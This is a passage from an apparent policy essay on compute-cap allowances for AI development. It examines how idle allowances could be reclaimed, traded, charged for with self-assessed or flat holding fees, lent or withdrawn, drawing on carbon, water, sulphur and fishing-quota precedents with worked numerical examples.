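A fund with a spending target can distort the cap. The Commission's estimate of €30 billion from 400 million allowances implies a price of €75. If the extra sales pushed the price down to €60, the bank would need to sell 500 million allowances to raise the same amount, which would push the price down further. Cludius and Graichen warn of this spiral, and cite a finding by the EU's financial markets regulator that auctioning only 35 million extra allowances in 2023 noticeably affected the price. They would leave changes in supply to fixed rules that firms know several years ahead. Similarly, a compute authority should not keep what it earns from reclaimed units, because an agency that pays its inspectors from those sales will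 seldom choose to cancel units instead.

The government could also pay the revenue out to everyone. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider a "Citizen's Dividend" funded by selling permits for compute and robots, and find that it amounts to a tax on capital plus a basic income. Their main concern is a future economy in which AI can do every essential task, so that nearly all income comes from owning machines. If permits took 30 per cent of that income and the government shared it equally, someone who owned ten times the average would have 7.3 times the average income instead of ten, and someone who owned nothing would have 0.3 times the average instead of zero.

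Ownership would stay concentrated, so the public would depend on the government to keep paying the dividend. The dividend would also have to grow with the stock of machines, or it would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to resist those increases. They also discuss an alternative, universal basic capital, which would give each person a share in the capital itself that they could not sell.

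Reclaimed units would be a poor basis for a dividend. They make up only 7 per cent of the cap in the example, and the payment would shrink towards zero as firms planned better. A dividend makes sense for a government that sells the whole cap, as Plan A's permit scheme would in effect allow.

### Reassignment between countries

Under a treaty, someone has to hold the pool of reclaimed allowances. An exporting government could use the pool to reward its friends, and the US government would in effect have held this role under the AI Diffusion Rule. An international secretariat would be more neutral, but the most powerful members may not trust it to decide who gets more computing power. If each country keeps its own firms' unused units, no government loses any to a rival, but the units may stay idle while firms elsewhere are short of compute.

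A country that expects to lose unused units to other countries will also press its firms to use them up before the checkpoint. Rivals will therefore probably find cancellation the easiest rule to agree on, since it gives neither side the other's units. Allies may find it simpler to share money than units. The European Commission already redistributes 10 per cent of auctioned carbon allowances to benefit lower-income member states, which can spend the proceeds even if they have no factories that need the allowances. Similarly, a poor country with no large data centres would gain more from a share of the auction revenue than from units it couldn't use.

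## Trade and holding charges as alternatives to expiry

If firms can sell their allowances, the authority may not need to take idle ones back. At $1 million a unit, Firm B gives up $240 million by keeping 240 units it won't use, so it has a reason to sell them without any official having to measure its use or hear an appeal. Tietenberg (2003) explains that permits in a competitive market move towards their highest-valued use, because a holder that gets little from a permit does better by selling it. On this view, an expiry rule is a clumsy substitute for B's financial incentive to sell.

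### Why the first owner may not matter

Coase's result about costless trade follows from a short calculation. Suppose a firm receives g units free, uses x units, and can buy or sell at a price p that it can't influence. If π(x) is its profit from the computation, its total profit is

π(x) + p × (g − x).

The firm does best to add computation until one more unit would earn only p. The size of the grant g changes the firm's wealth but not this stopping point, so D uses the same number of units whether it gets them free or buys them from B.

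Montgomery worked out the theory for pollution licences in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972), and Tietenberg calls the result "rather remarkable". Hahn and Stavins call it the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2012), and point out that the government can set the cap and let legislators hand out allowances to win support without changing the environmental outcome or the total cost of reaching it. Bornstein and Bedi's trading model has the same property, but it fixes the price in advance and leaves out market power, although they call the market for leading AI models an oligopoly.

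The property fails if trading is costly. If a unit is worth $1 million to D and $900,000 to B, but lawyers and security checks cost $150,000 a unit, B keeps it. A firm that doesn't know next year's price or rules will also keep spare units as insurance. B may also fear that if it sells 240 units, the authority will conclude that it never needed them and reduce its next grant.

Some holders don't respond to prices in the ordinary way. A regulated utility gains little from selling allowances if it must pass the proceeds to its customers, and a public laboratory gains little if the treasury would take the money. A government that holds allowances for strategic reasons may refuse any price. These holders tend to keep the allowances the authority first gave them.

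### When B will not sell to D

For compute, the most serious exception is market power, because a few rivals hold most of the capacity. Suppose D asks B for 120 idle units. D would earn V from them, so it can't offer more than V. If D's competition would cost B an amount L in lost profit, B will sell only for at least L. B therefore keeps the units idle when

L > V.

If V is $150 million and L is $200 million, no price suits both firms. If D sells mainly to customers that B doesn't serve, L might be only $60 million, and the two could agree on a price of $120 million, or $1 million a unit.

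Refusing to sell also benefits B only if it keeps D out. It does in the running example, because D needs at least 20 of B's units. If D could get all 120 units elsewhere, B would face the competition anyway and might as well sell.

The number of incumbents also affects whether one of them will sell to an entrant. In the Cournot model, a textbook account of competition among a few firms, identical firms choose how much to sell and their combined output sets the price. If demand is a straight line and a monopolist earns 100, each of two firms earns about 44, each of three earns 25 and each of four earns 16. A monopolist would refuse to sell to a rival, because it would lose 56 and the rival would gain only 44. With three incumbents, each loses only 9 when D enters, while D gains 16. B would therefore sell to D, and A and C would bear most of the losses.

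But the three incumbents together lose 27, which is more than D could pay. A and C would be willing to compensate B for refusing, and they may not need an explicit deal if each expects the others to refuse when their turn comes. So having three or four large holders does not guarantee a working market, particularly if B's product is the closest substitute for D's and most of the loss falls on B.

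### Limits, disclosure and compulsory offers

A position limit caps how much one firm may hold. Because it restricts size rather than idleness, it is an imprecise way to deal with unused allowances. A limit of 25 per cent of the cap, or 250 units, would force B to sell 50 units but let it keep 190 idle. The same limit would force A to sell 250 units, 200 of which A was using. B could also sell its 50 units to C. A position limit works better when applied to purchases, as in the auctions of reclaimed units.

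With disclosure, D would know whom to approach and competition officials would have a reason to ask questions, but L and V would not change. If the authority publishes every sale by name, A and C can also see immediately whether B has sold to D. Publishing each firm's holdings and unused units, but only totals for trades, would help entrants without making it so easy for incumbents to police one another.

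The authority could go further and require B to offer its idle units at an auction with no minimum price, with the proceeds going to B. It would again have to bar B from bidding. But the rule needs a use test to decide which units are idle, and B could make 120 units look used by spending $8.4 million on electricity, at the earlier figure of about $70,000 a unit. That is far less than it would lose to competition from D.

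The authority can avoid the use test by making every firm offer a fixed share for sale each year, say 10 per cent of its grant. A would offer 50 units, B 30 and C 15, for a total of 95. B can't avoid this by running pointless jobs. The cost falls on C, which uses all its units and would have to buy 15 from the others to keep its current allowance.

### Unused water in the Murray-Darling basin

Trade can also bring too many unused allowances into use. In the Murray-Darling basin in south-eastern Australia, farmers hold licences to take river water, and for decades many of them took little or none. A licence is called a sleeper if its holder uses none of its water in a year, and a dozer if the holder uses very little. Livestock farms in New South Wales often kept such licences in reserve for droughts.

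*Water buybacks and water trading*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, says that water use grew through the 1970s and 1980s. New South Wales issued no new licences after 1986 because it feared farmers would take too much water, but it left unused licences valid. These came into use as farms changed hands, as farmers took up new activities and, later, as the water market grew. In a pilot project for interstate trade, 99 per cent of the 9.5 billion litres sold was water the sellers had not been using. A 2004 assessment found that sleeper and dozer licences made up half of sales in northern Victoria.

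These figures describe what sellers had been doing with their water, not how total extraction changed, so they can't be used to separate the effect of trade from the other causes. But when a buyer irrigates with water that the seller used to leave in the river, extraction rises by nearly the whole amount traded unless someone else takes less. The National Water Commission, a government advisory body, said that the revived licences leave less water for the environment where total extraction has no effective limit, and make other holders' water less reliable where it has one, because more people are drawing on the same total.

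The government later paid to undo some of this, aiming to reduce extraction by 2,750 billion litres a year, partly through a A$3.1 billion programme that bought water rights from willing sellers. By January 2013 it had secured purchases averaging about 1,119 billion litres a year. In a survey of more than 500 sellers, about 60 per cent had sold only part of their entitlement, and around half of those said the sale had little effect on their production. Some had changed how they farmed, but others may have sold water they could spare. Buying an unused licence prevents future use but does not reduce current extraction.

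Sales also hurt some neighbours, because irrigators who stayed on a shared channel had to cover its upkeep and the water lost along the way. In one scheme with 17 licences, a farmer told the senators that he was the only holder left and could not justify turning on the pumps. Firms that share a data-centre campus could face similar bills if one of them sells its allowances and leaves.

If a compute cap was safe only because firms left part of it unused, trade could make it unsafe, just as reusing reclaimed units could. In the running example, either could raise use from 660 units to 1,000.

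Suppose the authority anticipates this and first lowers the cap to 700 by cutting every holding by 30 per cent. A now has 350 units but needs 450, and C has 105 but needs 150. B has 210 and needs 60. At $1 million a unit, A and C must pay B $145 million to carry on as before, so the firm that left its allowance idle profits from the correction. The authority could instead cancel the idle units before trade begins, as New South Wales could have done in 1986. That would spare A and C, but it is a clawback and brings the same problems with safety pauses and padding. Cancelling the units would still be easier before trade than after, when they belong to a firm that has paid for them and is using them.

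### A flat holding charge

Trade makes an idle unit costly to keep only if someone wants to buy it, while a holding charge does so whether or not there is a buyer. If the authority charges $100,000 a year for every unit a firm holds, B would pay $24 million a year to keep all 240 of its idle units, so it will return any that it values at less than $100,000 a year.

The charge is the same for used and idle units, so B can't reduce it by running pointless jobs, and the authority needs no use test. A developer that halts training for safety reasons pays no more than if it had carried on. These are advantages over a clawback. The main difficulty is setting the level. A charge well below the market price leads holders to release few units, while a high one drives out holders with modest but worthwhile uses, such as universities.

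A flat charge also fails against a firm that wants to block a rival. When B sells 120 units to D, the charge of $12 million a year passes to D, which lowers the most D can offer from $150 million to $138 million. B saves the $12 million, so its total gain from selling is still $150 million, less than the $200 million it would lose. If the authority cancels returned units, B can even return them, which ends the charge and still keeps D out. To prevent this, the authority would have to offer returned units to entrants before cancelling any.

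A charge on idle units alone would work better in theory, because D would not have to pay it. At $500,000 a unit, keeping 120 units idle would cost B $60 million, which is more than the $50 million gap between L and V, so B would sell if it could not pad. But B would pad, because padding would cost it far less than the charge.

### A price at which anyone may buy

In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a property tax to help developing countries raise revenue. Owners would state their property's value, pay tax on that amount and have to sell to anyone who offered it. Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, see the tax as a way to get property to those who value it most. An owner who can refuse every offer will hold out for more than the property is worth to her, so some worthwhile sales fail. Taxing her on the price she sets gives her a reason to ask for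 less. According to Overcoming Bias' *Between Property and Liability*, one benefit of such a tax is that it discourages people from keeping things they don't use.

*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) applies the idea to licences. Long licences encourage holders to invest but keep newcomers out, and short ones do the reverse. A depreciating licence lasts indefinitely, but the holder pays a yearly percentage of a price it sets. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) proposed a rate of about 10 to 20 per cent for a band of US radio spectrum. It also gives an equivalent description of a 10 per cent licence, in which a tenth of the licence returns to the regulator each year. The holder buys that tenth back at a price it chooses, but must then sell the whole licence to anyone who offers ten times as much. A public register would list every asking price.

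The holder's choice of price follows from a short calculation. *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (2017) restates the set-up, in which the holder can't observe how much the buyer values the asset. Let v be what the units are worth to the holder, p the price it declares, τ (tau) the rate of the charge, and q the chance that a buyer turns up who will pay p. The holder's expected return is

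q × p + (1 − q) × v − τ × p.

Raising p by a dollar brings in an extra dollar with probability q and costs τ dollars for certain. It also scares off some buyers, and each lost sale costs the holder p − v. If s is the amount by which q falls for each extra dollar, the best price satisfies

p − v = (q − τ) / s.

When the rate is below the chance of a sale, the holder declares a price above v, the value of the units to it. When the two are equal, it declares exactly v. When the rate is higher, it declares less than v and may lose units to a buyer who values them less than it does.

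Suppose B values its block of 120 idle units at $40 million as a reserve against sudden demand and, for now, has no wish to block anyone. It expects one possible buyer this year, whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to $200 million. A sale would be worthwhile whenever that value exceeds $40 million, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The formula gives these results:

| Rate of charge | Declared price ($m) | Chance of a sale | Yearly charge ($m) | Expected loss from failed sales ($m) |
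|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 40% | 0 | 16 |
| 10% | 110 | 45% | 11 | 12.25 |
| 20% | 100 | 50% | 20 | 9 |
| 80% | 40 | 80% | 32 | 0 |

A 20 per cent charge lowers the price by only a sixth but removes 44 per cent of the loss. Posner and Weyl explain that this happens because the first sales a small price cut makes possible are those in which the buyer gains most. They therefore suggest a moderate rate, 5 to 10 per cent for assets such as houses.

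Milgrom and colleagues also expect the charge to deter hoarding, since a firm that declares a high price to keep others out must pay a high fee every year. The fee does discourage hoarding, but it may not be enough to stop a firm like B. In the earlier case, D would earn $150 million from the units, and B would lose $200 million if D got them. With a 10 per cent charge, D can pay only about $136 million, because it would then owe nearly $14 million itself. B can keep D out by declaring slightly more than $136 million and paying a charge of about $14 million. If B sold, it would receive $136 million and lose $200 million, a net loss of $64 million. Blocking therefore leaves B $50 million better off than selling, the same as with no charge.

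If both firms know the figures and face the same charge, the rate doesn't change that result, because the charge lowers what D can offer by as much as it raises B's cost of holding the units. A self-assessed price therefore helps when B is holding out for more money but fails when B is holding the units to keep D out, although the public still collects the $14 million.

### Investment and forced sale

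A charge on declared value also falls on improvements. Posner and Weyl give the example of an owner who can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. She invests if the tax is 10 per cent, because she keeps $90,000 of the gain, but not if it is 30 per cent, because she then keeps only $70,000.

A firm can't improve an allowance, but it invests heavily in chips that it needs the allowance to run. C uses its 150 units on about 17,000 chips, which cost $685 million at $40,000 each. Suppose its lasting claim to those units would fetch $300 million, and losing it would force C to sell the chips at half price. C would need another $342 million to cover its loss on the chips, so it would declare about $642 million and pay about $64 million a year at 10 per cent. More than half of that charge is in effect a tax on chips. An authority that wants to slow AI development may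 not mind, but the charge would fall just as heavily on a firm that runs medical models as on one that trains the most dangerous systems.

Critics object more strongly to the forced sale. In *Property Attachments*, Fennell (2019) writes of belongings placed "perpetually on the block". In the legal terms she uses, the proposal replaces a property rule, under which an owner may refuse any offer, with a liability rule, under which others can take the thing if they pay. *Radical Markets*, the Cato Institute's review of Posner and Weyl's later book, calls the forced sale of a home "horrific". People don't form such attachments to compute allowances, and most of the firms that would hold them are large companies.

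The same review's more useful point for compute is that owners have little power to hold out when close substitutes are available. Units of a compute allowance are identical, so if fifty firms had some to spare, D could buy from someone other than B, and there would be little holdout for a self-assessed charge to solve. Posner and Weyl themselves recommend rates of only about 1 per cent for assets that trade easily and depend heavily on investment. With three or four large holders, holdout is a real problem, but part of it is blocking, which the charge doesn't solve.

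Forced sale can even help the incumbents. Once D has bought its 120 units, it can be forced to sell them too. If D declares the $136 million it paid, B can buy them back at that price and recover the $200 million of profit it was losing to D's competition. D would have to declare close to $200 million to deter B, and pay the charge on that amount, though the units earn it only $150 million. To prevent this, the authority would need to bar large holders and recent sellers from forcing a purchase.

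A developer that has paused for safety has a similar worry. It must either declare a high price and pay a larger charge on units it isn't using, or declare a low price and risk losing them to a rival that tests less. Any buyer should have to pass the same security review as the seller, so only a few firms could buy the units even under a rule that "anyone may buy".

Units that are worth more together cause a further difficulty. Posner and Weyl describe a three-panel painting whose panels are worth $1 million each but $10 million as a set, and would let the owner list the set as one item. A training run needs the same protection, because a buyer that took 10 of its 120 units could ruin it. But B could use the same freedom to bundle its 240 idle units with the 60 it uses and declare one price that D can't afford. Posner and Weyl expect owners to avoid needless bundles because they want to make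 sales, but a hoarder doesn't want to sell.

Milgrom and colleagues offer a milder version, the foothold auction, in which licences change hands only at auctions held, for example, every three years. To match a 10 per cent charge, the current holder would pay 30 per cent of the final price if it won and receive 70 per cent if it lost. If B's block fetched $100 million, B would pay $30 million to keep it or receive $70 million to give it up. Fixed dates suit training runs far better than a sale that could happen at any time, though compute auctions would probably have to be yearly.

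### Lending idle quota

Companies that run their own AI clusters already let teams lend idle allowances rather than lose them. AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance* describes a system for clusters that several teams share. An administrator gives each team a quota of AI chips, ordinary processors and memory. If the administrator specifies only chips, the software adds processors and memory in proportion so that the team can run jobs. The administrator can also let teams borrow what others leave unused, and the lending team keeps its quota.

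This removes much of the reason to pad usage, since a team that lends its spare chips in March still has its quota in April. A compute authority could copy this feature by letting B lend this year's units while keeping its claim to next year's, and by counting lent units as used. Like returning airport slots for a season, lending would suit a paused developer, and it would also earn the developer some money. The authority should allow only firms with adequate safeguards to borrow.

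Other features don't carry over so easily. Teams in one company have a common employer, which gains when any of them does useful work, and an administrator who can overrule a team that refuses to share. B has no such employer or administrator. If competition from D would cost B more than D can pay, B will refuse to lend for the same reason that it refuses to sell. The authority could require B to lend idle units, but it would then need a use test, and B would pad its usage to pass.

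Loans between rivals would also need a fixed term that neither side could cut short. Inside a company, the owner can usually reclaim its chips quickly, and the borrower's job waits. If B could do the same with units it had lent to D, it could recall them a week before D's training run was due to finish. Short terms are expensive for D because it needs about 14,000 chips to use 120 units over a year, but about 55,000 to use them in three months. D could rent the extra chips, though not from B if it wants to keep its model secret.

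Finally, the purpose of lending inside a company is to increase the use of machines it has already bought. Lending under an authority's cap can also increase total use, so if the cap was safe only because firms left units idle, the authority should lower it before allowing lending, as it should before allowing trade.

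## Withdrawing allowances from incumbents

Cutting every holding before trade begins takes units from firms that already have them, as does almost any other way of making room for entrants. Never granting the units is far easier. The Trump administration probably found it easier to drop the AI Diffusion Rule because no business yet depended on an allowance under it.

### Why holders usually win

In the earlier example, C's lasting claim to 150 units a year would sell for $300 million, or $2 million a unit. At that price, a rule that takes 50 units from Firm A costs it $100 million, so A can sensibly spend several million on lawyers and lobbyists to stop it. If the public would gain twice as much, $200 million spread evenly over 100 million households, each household would gain only $2, too little for most people to write to a legislator. Firm D has a strong interest in the outcome, but firms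 that don't exist yet can't lobby.

Trade makes withdrawal even harder. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that a privilege such as a taxi licence enriches only its first holders. Later holders pay full price for it and earn just an ordinary return. Suppose B gets its units free and sells D a lasting claim to 120 of them for $240 million. If the authority then ends all claims, D loses the full $240 million, while B keeps it. D will therefore defend the privilege as hard as B would have, and will have a better argument that withdrawal is unfair.

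The trap develops gradually, as rights change hands. In Iceland's fishing quota system, it seems to have been only partly complete by 2016, some 25 years after the current system began. Measured by what holders had spent on buying quota, it was generally less than 60 per cent complete, though this result depends heavily on assumptions.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) explains why firms may want a quota. A pollution tax takes money from every firm, whereas a quota restricts the industry's output and raises its prices, as a cartel would. Existing firms keep the gain if they get their shares free. By this argument, large AI companies might welcome a compute cap with free allowances and then fight any attempt to withdraw them.

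Organised interests don't always win, however. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) examines how Congress divided the sulphur allowances it created in 1990. States that mined and burned high-sulphur coal had blocked laws to cut sulphur emissions for years, but they received fewer allowances than plausible neutral formulas would have given them. Some of these states may have accepted fewer allowances in later years in return for more between 1995 and 1999. If so, incumbents care most about the next few years, and a government can get their consent to a later withdrawal in return for fairly little.

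### How sulphur allowances lost their value

When Congress created sulphur allowances, it tried to preserve the government's power to withdraw them. Under section 403(f) of the Clean Air Act, an allowance is a "limited authorization" to emit that "does not constitute a property right", and nothing in the law limits the authority of the United States to "terminate or limit" it.

Each allowance covered one ton of sulphur dioxide, and power companies could save unused ones indefinitely. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a stricter rule for the eastern states. From 2010, power stations there would have to hand in two newly issued allowances for each ton, and later almost three. Allowances issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so they looked worth saving, and the price reached about $1,600 a ton at the end of 2005.

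In 2008 a federal appeals court found the rule unlawful, partly because no statute had given EPA the power to limit allowances, which section 403(f) preserves for the United States. The court let the rule stand while EPA wrote a replacement. The replacement, issued in 2011, created new allowances and did not accept the old ones. Companies could still use the old allowances to meet the limits set in 1990, but by then those limits were so easy to meet that hardly anyone needed to buy more. At the government's 2012 auction, an allowance sold for under a dollar.

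EPA had not cancelled any allowances, and section 403(f) gave holders little basis for claiming compensation. But companies that had cut pollution early and saved their allowances lost nearly all of the allowances' value. If a compute authority treated saved units this way, firms would learn to use their units immediately. The authority can avoid this by publishing in advance what happens to saved units when the rules change.

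### Claims for compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If a regulation only reduces the value of property, courts usually weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Courts apply that test only if the holder has a property right, and they often find that a permit doesn't give it one.

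In 1997 Congress passed a law cancelling the federal permits that the American Pelagic Fishing Company had obtained for a very large trawler it had fitted out. A federal appeals court refused the company compensation in 2004 because owning a vessel did not include a right to fish in federal waters. The same court had earlier rejected a claim by Mitchell Arms, whose rifle import permits the government had revoked. Owning AI chips would probably bring no right to run them without limit under a federal cap, and an import allowance would support an even weaker claim to compensation. But the chips themselves are plainly property, so the authority would have to pay A if it ordered A to hand them over.

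European holders have somewhat stronger legal grounds to object. Under EU law, a company may have a legitimate expectation if an authority gave it precise and unconditional assurances, and the European Court of Human Rights has treated a business's interest in its licence as a possession since a Swedish restaurant case in 1989. Governments still have considerable discretion under both doctrines. The restaurant lost its claim over the withdrawn licence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice let Luxembourg reclaim unused carbon allowances from the steelmaker ArcelorMittal without compensation. Luxembourg had issued them because the company had not reported in time that a plant had stopped operating. In 2018 the same court dismissed a Polish challenge to the Market Stability Reserve that relied partly on legitimate expectations.

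Foreign investors can also sue under investment treaties. A subsidiary of Koch Industries, an American conglomerate, bought about US$30 million of carbon allowances from Ontario in May 2018, shortly before a new provincial government cancelled the scheme. Koch brought a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal dismissed it in 2024, mainly because the majority found that the allowances were not property under Ontario law and so were not a protected investment.

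Koch was only a trader in Ontario's allowances. Spain has lost many arbitrations to investors who owned solar or wind plants, after it cut the payments they had been promised. A foreign company with a large data centre would be more like those investors than like Koch, because the building is an investment even if the allowance isn't.

### Wording that keeps withdrawal open

A compute grant could deal with most of these points in a short clause:

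> This allowance is a permission to use a stated share of the yearly cap. It is not property as against the government. It ends on 31 December 2031, and no holder has a right to renewal. The Authority may reduce, suspend or end it sooner on the grounds listed in this Act. The Authority owes no compensation for the allowance or for equipment bought to use it. Anyone who buys it or lends against it does so on these terms.

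The clause names the Authority because EPA's rule failed partly because the agency lacked such a power. The words "as against the government" let a holder sue a thief or a dishonest seller. In 2012, an English court held that EU carbon allowances were property in a dispute over some that a fraudster had stolen. The last sentence is for later buyers, who can then offer a lower price to account for the risk of withdrawal and have less reason to feel cheated.

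Such wording can't exclude every claim. Human-rights courts decide for themselves what counts as a possession. A national statute also doesn't override a treaty, so governments should exempt allowance decisions from investor claims in the treaties they sign as well. Officials can weaken the clause if, for example, they renew every allowance without a review for ten years, because holders and their banks will come to expect renewal.

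### Ten years' notice in the Faroe Islands

Faroese fishing licences show how that happens. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, have about 50,000 people and get 95 per cent of their export income from fish. *Redistributing resource rights in a resource-dependent economy* (Petersen, 2017) describes how, from 1994, the government mostly gave licences to those who had fished before. A licence typically ran for ten years, but the government extended it by a year every year, so it never came closer to expiring. Buyers began to pay far more for a licensed vessel than the vessel itself was worth.

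In 2007 Parliament stopped the extensions, so all licences were due to end on 1 January 2018. Deciding what would follow took almost the whole ten years. In October 2016 a government commission proposed recalling the rights over another ten years and auctioning 23 per cent of the catch each year. Jóannes Jacobsen, an economist at the University of the Faroe Islands, wanted to recall everything at once and sell it in small lots, perhaps one fishing trip at a time. The shipowners wanted to keep the old system, arguing that it let them invest for the long term. With less than a year to go, Petersen reported, there was still no agreement.

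Meanwhile, the government held trial auctions. Only five companies had rights to pelagic (open-water) fish such as mackerel and herring. Laksa notes in *Auctions for Quota* that collusion and a lack of new bidders are greater dangers when there are so few operators. A compute auction would face the same dangers.

An early version of the Faroese fisheries reform would have auctioned 25 per cent of the 2018 quotas, and FiskerForum reported that the industry was nervous about it. Parliament passed a milder law on 13 December 2017, less than three weeks before the licences ended. It set the auctioned share at 15 per cent for mackerel and herring and 25 per cent for blue whiting, according to the Government of the Faroe Islands' *The Faroese Parliament passes fisheries reform* (2018). For cod, haddock and saithe in Faroese waters, the law would auction only the catch above a threshold that nobody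 then expected to be reached. Existing operators kept access to the rest for at least eight years, for a fee. Buyers at auction had to use their rights, and any left unused would revert to the government.

The law was also meant to replace a system of limited fishing days with quotas for bottom-dwelling fish, but that change never took effect. The government postponed it once, and Parliament then delayed it again until January 2020, according to KVF's *Quota system postponed until 2020* (2018). After the August 2019 election, the new fisheries minister, Jacob Vestergaard, announced that the fishing days would stay. He also planned to guarantee ten years' notice before the government could end a ship's licence, according to KVF's *New fisheries law* (2019).

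The auctions ended in 2020. *User Rights in Pelagic Fishery and Fish-Farming on the Faroe Islands* (Mrdalo, 2022) describes the change as a return to grandfathering, with licences valid until 1 January 2033, and reports that the pelagic companies had been hostile to both auctions and quota for newcomers. The 2017 law had banned private sales of licences, but Faroese Seafood's *Fisheries Management in the Faroe Islands* describes the rights under the new law as freely transferable, which means the transitional gains trap can start again.

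Holders still pay for their quota, so Ellefsen (2023) overstates a little in *Fisheries in the Faroes* by calling quota shares "free gifts" from Parliament. But they pay less than before. By Mrdalo's figures, fees and auction payments together were 25.4 per cent of revenue from the three main pelagic species in 2019, and fees alone were 14.7 per cent in 2020. Winning bids averaged 1.32 kroner a kilogram from 2016 to 2019, while the ordinary fee averaged 0.41 kroner from 2014 to 2020. The bids probably overstate what the whole catch would fetch, because a company that has already paid for its ship can afford to bid high for a little extra fish.

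The long notice solved the legal problem, because once the old licences had ended, the government could auction part of the catch without buying anything back. But the notice also gave the shipowners ten years to organise, and it could not bind the parliament elected in 2019.

### Fixed tonnes in New Zealand

New Zealand created a much more expensive problem for itself in 1986, when it permanently granted most fishing quota as fixed weights of fish. A company with 100 tonnes of snapper quota could catch 100 tonnes every year, however many snapper were left. *ITQs in New Zealand* (Mace and Sissenwine, 1992) reports that officials chose fixed amounts to give companies certainty, and because they expected fish stocks to grow, which would let the state sell more quota later. If the state needed to reduce the catch, it would buy quota at the market price.

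The state had to start buying before the scheme opened. For inshore fish, it had assigned each fisher the average catch from his best two years out of three, and about 1,400 of the 1,800 fishers appealed for more. The resulting claims far exceeded the catch limits for several species. The state asked for offers to sell, but buying 60 per cent of the necessary reduction at the prices fishers first named would have cost about NZ$100 million. It then held another round at a lower fixed price and warned that it would cut the remaining excess without payment. In the end it bought about the same share of the reduction, 15,700 tonnes, for NZ$42.4 million, or about NZ$2,700 a tonne, and cut another 9,500 tonnes without payment.

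Much of the money still bought fish that nobody would have caught. The four species below accounted for more than 85 per cent of the spending (thousands of tonnes):

| | Fishers' combined claims | Catch, 1985–86 | Limit, 1986–87 | Catch, 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapper | 12.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| School shark | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Rig (a small shark) | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Hapuku and bass | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

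For snapper, the state removed claims to 5,700 tonnes, although the latest catch exceeded the new limit by only 2,100 tonnes. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that fishers had inflated their catches because they expected quotas. They conclude that the buy-back may have had little effect on the number of fish killed. A compute authority that bought back B's 240 idle units at $2 million each would spend $480 million without reducing this year's computation.

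For a few years the arrangement looked profitable. The state collected NZ$84.2 million from selling and leasing quota, mostly for hoki, a deep-water fish, after a survey that grossly overestimated the stock. It also charged a yearly royalty on quota held, whether or not the holder caught the fish, to discourage people from keeping quota idle. Despite this holding charge, boats caught only 66 per cent of the combined limits in 1988–89. Many limits were probably higher than the fish stocks could supply, so the figure is weak evidence of hoarding.

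Scientists then found that orange roughy, a valuable deep-water species, breeds far more slowly than they had thought. The catch limit for the largest stock was three times the most optimistic estimate of what boats could take each year without depleting it. Mace and Sissenwine estimated that buying back enough orange roughy quota would cost NZ$60 million to NZ$150 million. Early plans had included a fund to save money from royalties and quota sales for such purchases, but the government never set it up and spent the money elsewhere.

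Parliament instead made each company's quota a share of the total catch the minister allowed each year, starting on 1 April 1990. If the total falls by a third, every quota falls by a third without the state buying any back. The change took about a year, which surprised Mace and Sissenwine given how much money was at stake.

In return for the companies giving up their fixed tonnes, the government froze royalty rates for five years and promised to pass the royalties back to the industry as compensation for cuts. But the species that most needed cuts also brought in most of the royalties, so larger cuts left less money for compensation. The companies sued the government for NZ$150 million, and the two sides settled.

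The new rule did not make cuts easy to carry out either. The government had agreed to lower the limit for the largest orange roughy stock by 5,000 tonnes a year. By the end of 1991 the limit had fallen from 32,800 to 23,800 tonnes, but the sustainable catch was perhaps 7,000 to 9,000. The industry opposed further cuts, and the government postponed them even though scientists warned of a greater risk of collapse.

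Less organised fishers got worse terms. In the years before 1986, the New Zealand government pushed part-time fishers, many of them Maori, out of the industry without compensation. Maori groups then went to court under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Maori and the British Crown, and won recognition of a right to part of the fishing quota. A group that loses out in the first allocation may therefore later bring a claim that the authority has to meet from other holders' shares.

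### What each method costs

The methods used in these fisheries differ mainly in who bears the loss. Suppose the authority wants to reduce A's 500 units by 10 per cent of what remains each year. A would have 450 units after one year, 405 after two and 295 after five. The authority could make the same reductions by buying the units from A. At $2 million for each lasting claim, it would pay about $410 million over five years, including $100 million in the first year for units that A already leaves idle. If the reductions were automatic, the public would pay nothing and A's owners would bear the loss.

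A's loss from a gradual reduction is smaller than it may seem. A unit earns $1 million a year in these examples, yet a permanent claim to it sells for only $2 million. Buyers must therefore discount future income very heavily, at 50 per cent a year, because chips, algorithms and rules change so fast. If the discount rate is d and the authority gives T years' notice, a holder keeps this share of its claim's value:

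1 − 1/(1 + d)ᵀ

| What happens to A's claim, worth $1 billion | Value A keeps ($m) | Public payments ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at once, without payment | 0 | 0 |
| Ends after 3 years' notice | 704 | 0 |
| Ends after 10 years' notice | 983 | 0 |
| Falls by 10% a year | 750 | 0 |
| Authority buys all 500 units now | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a 10 per cent discount rate, three years' notice would preserve only a quarter of a fishing right's value, and ten years' notice about 61 per cent. The Faroese period is a poor model for compute, and three years is more sensible. With ten years' notice, A would lose almost nothing, while the public would wait through several generations of AI for the units.

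A gradual reduction also fits the normal replacement of hardware. If A replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it can keep pace with a 10 per cent reduction by buying fewer replacements, without switching off any working chips. Like a flat holding charge, a gradual reduction doesn't reward padding or penalise a safety pause. But C, which uses all its 150 units, loses 15 in the first year and must buy them back or use less compute.

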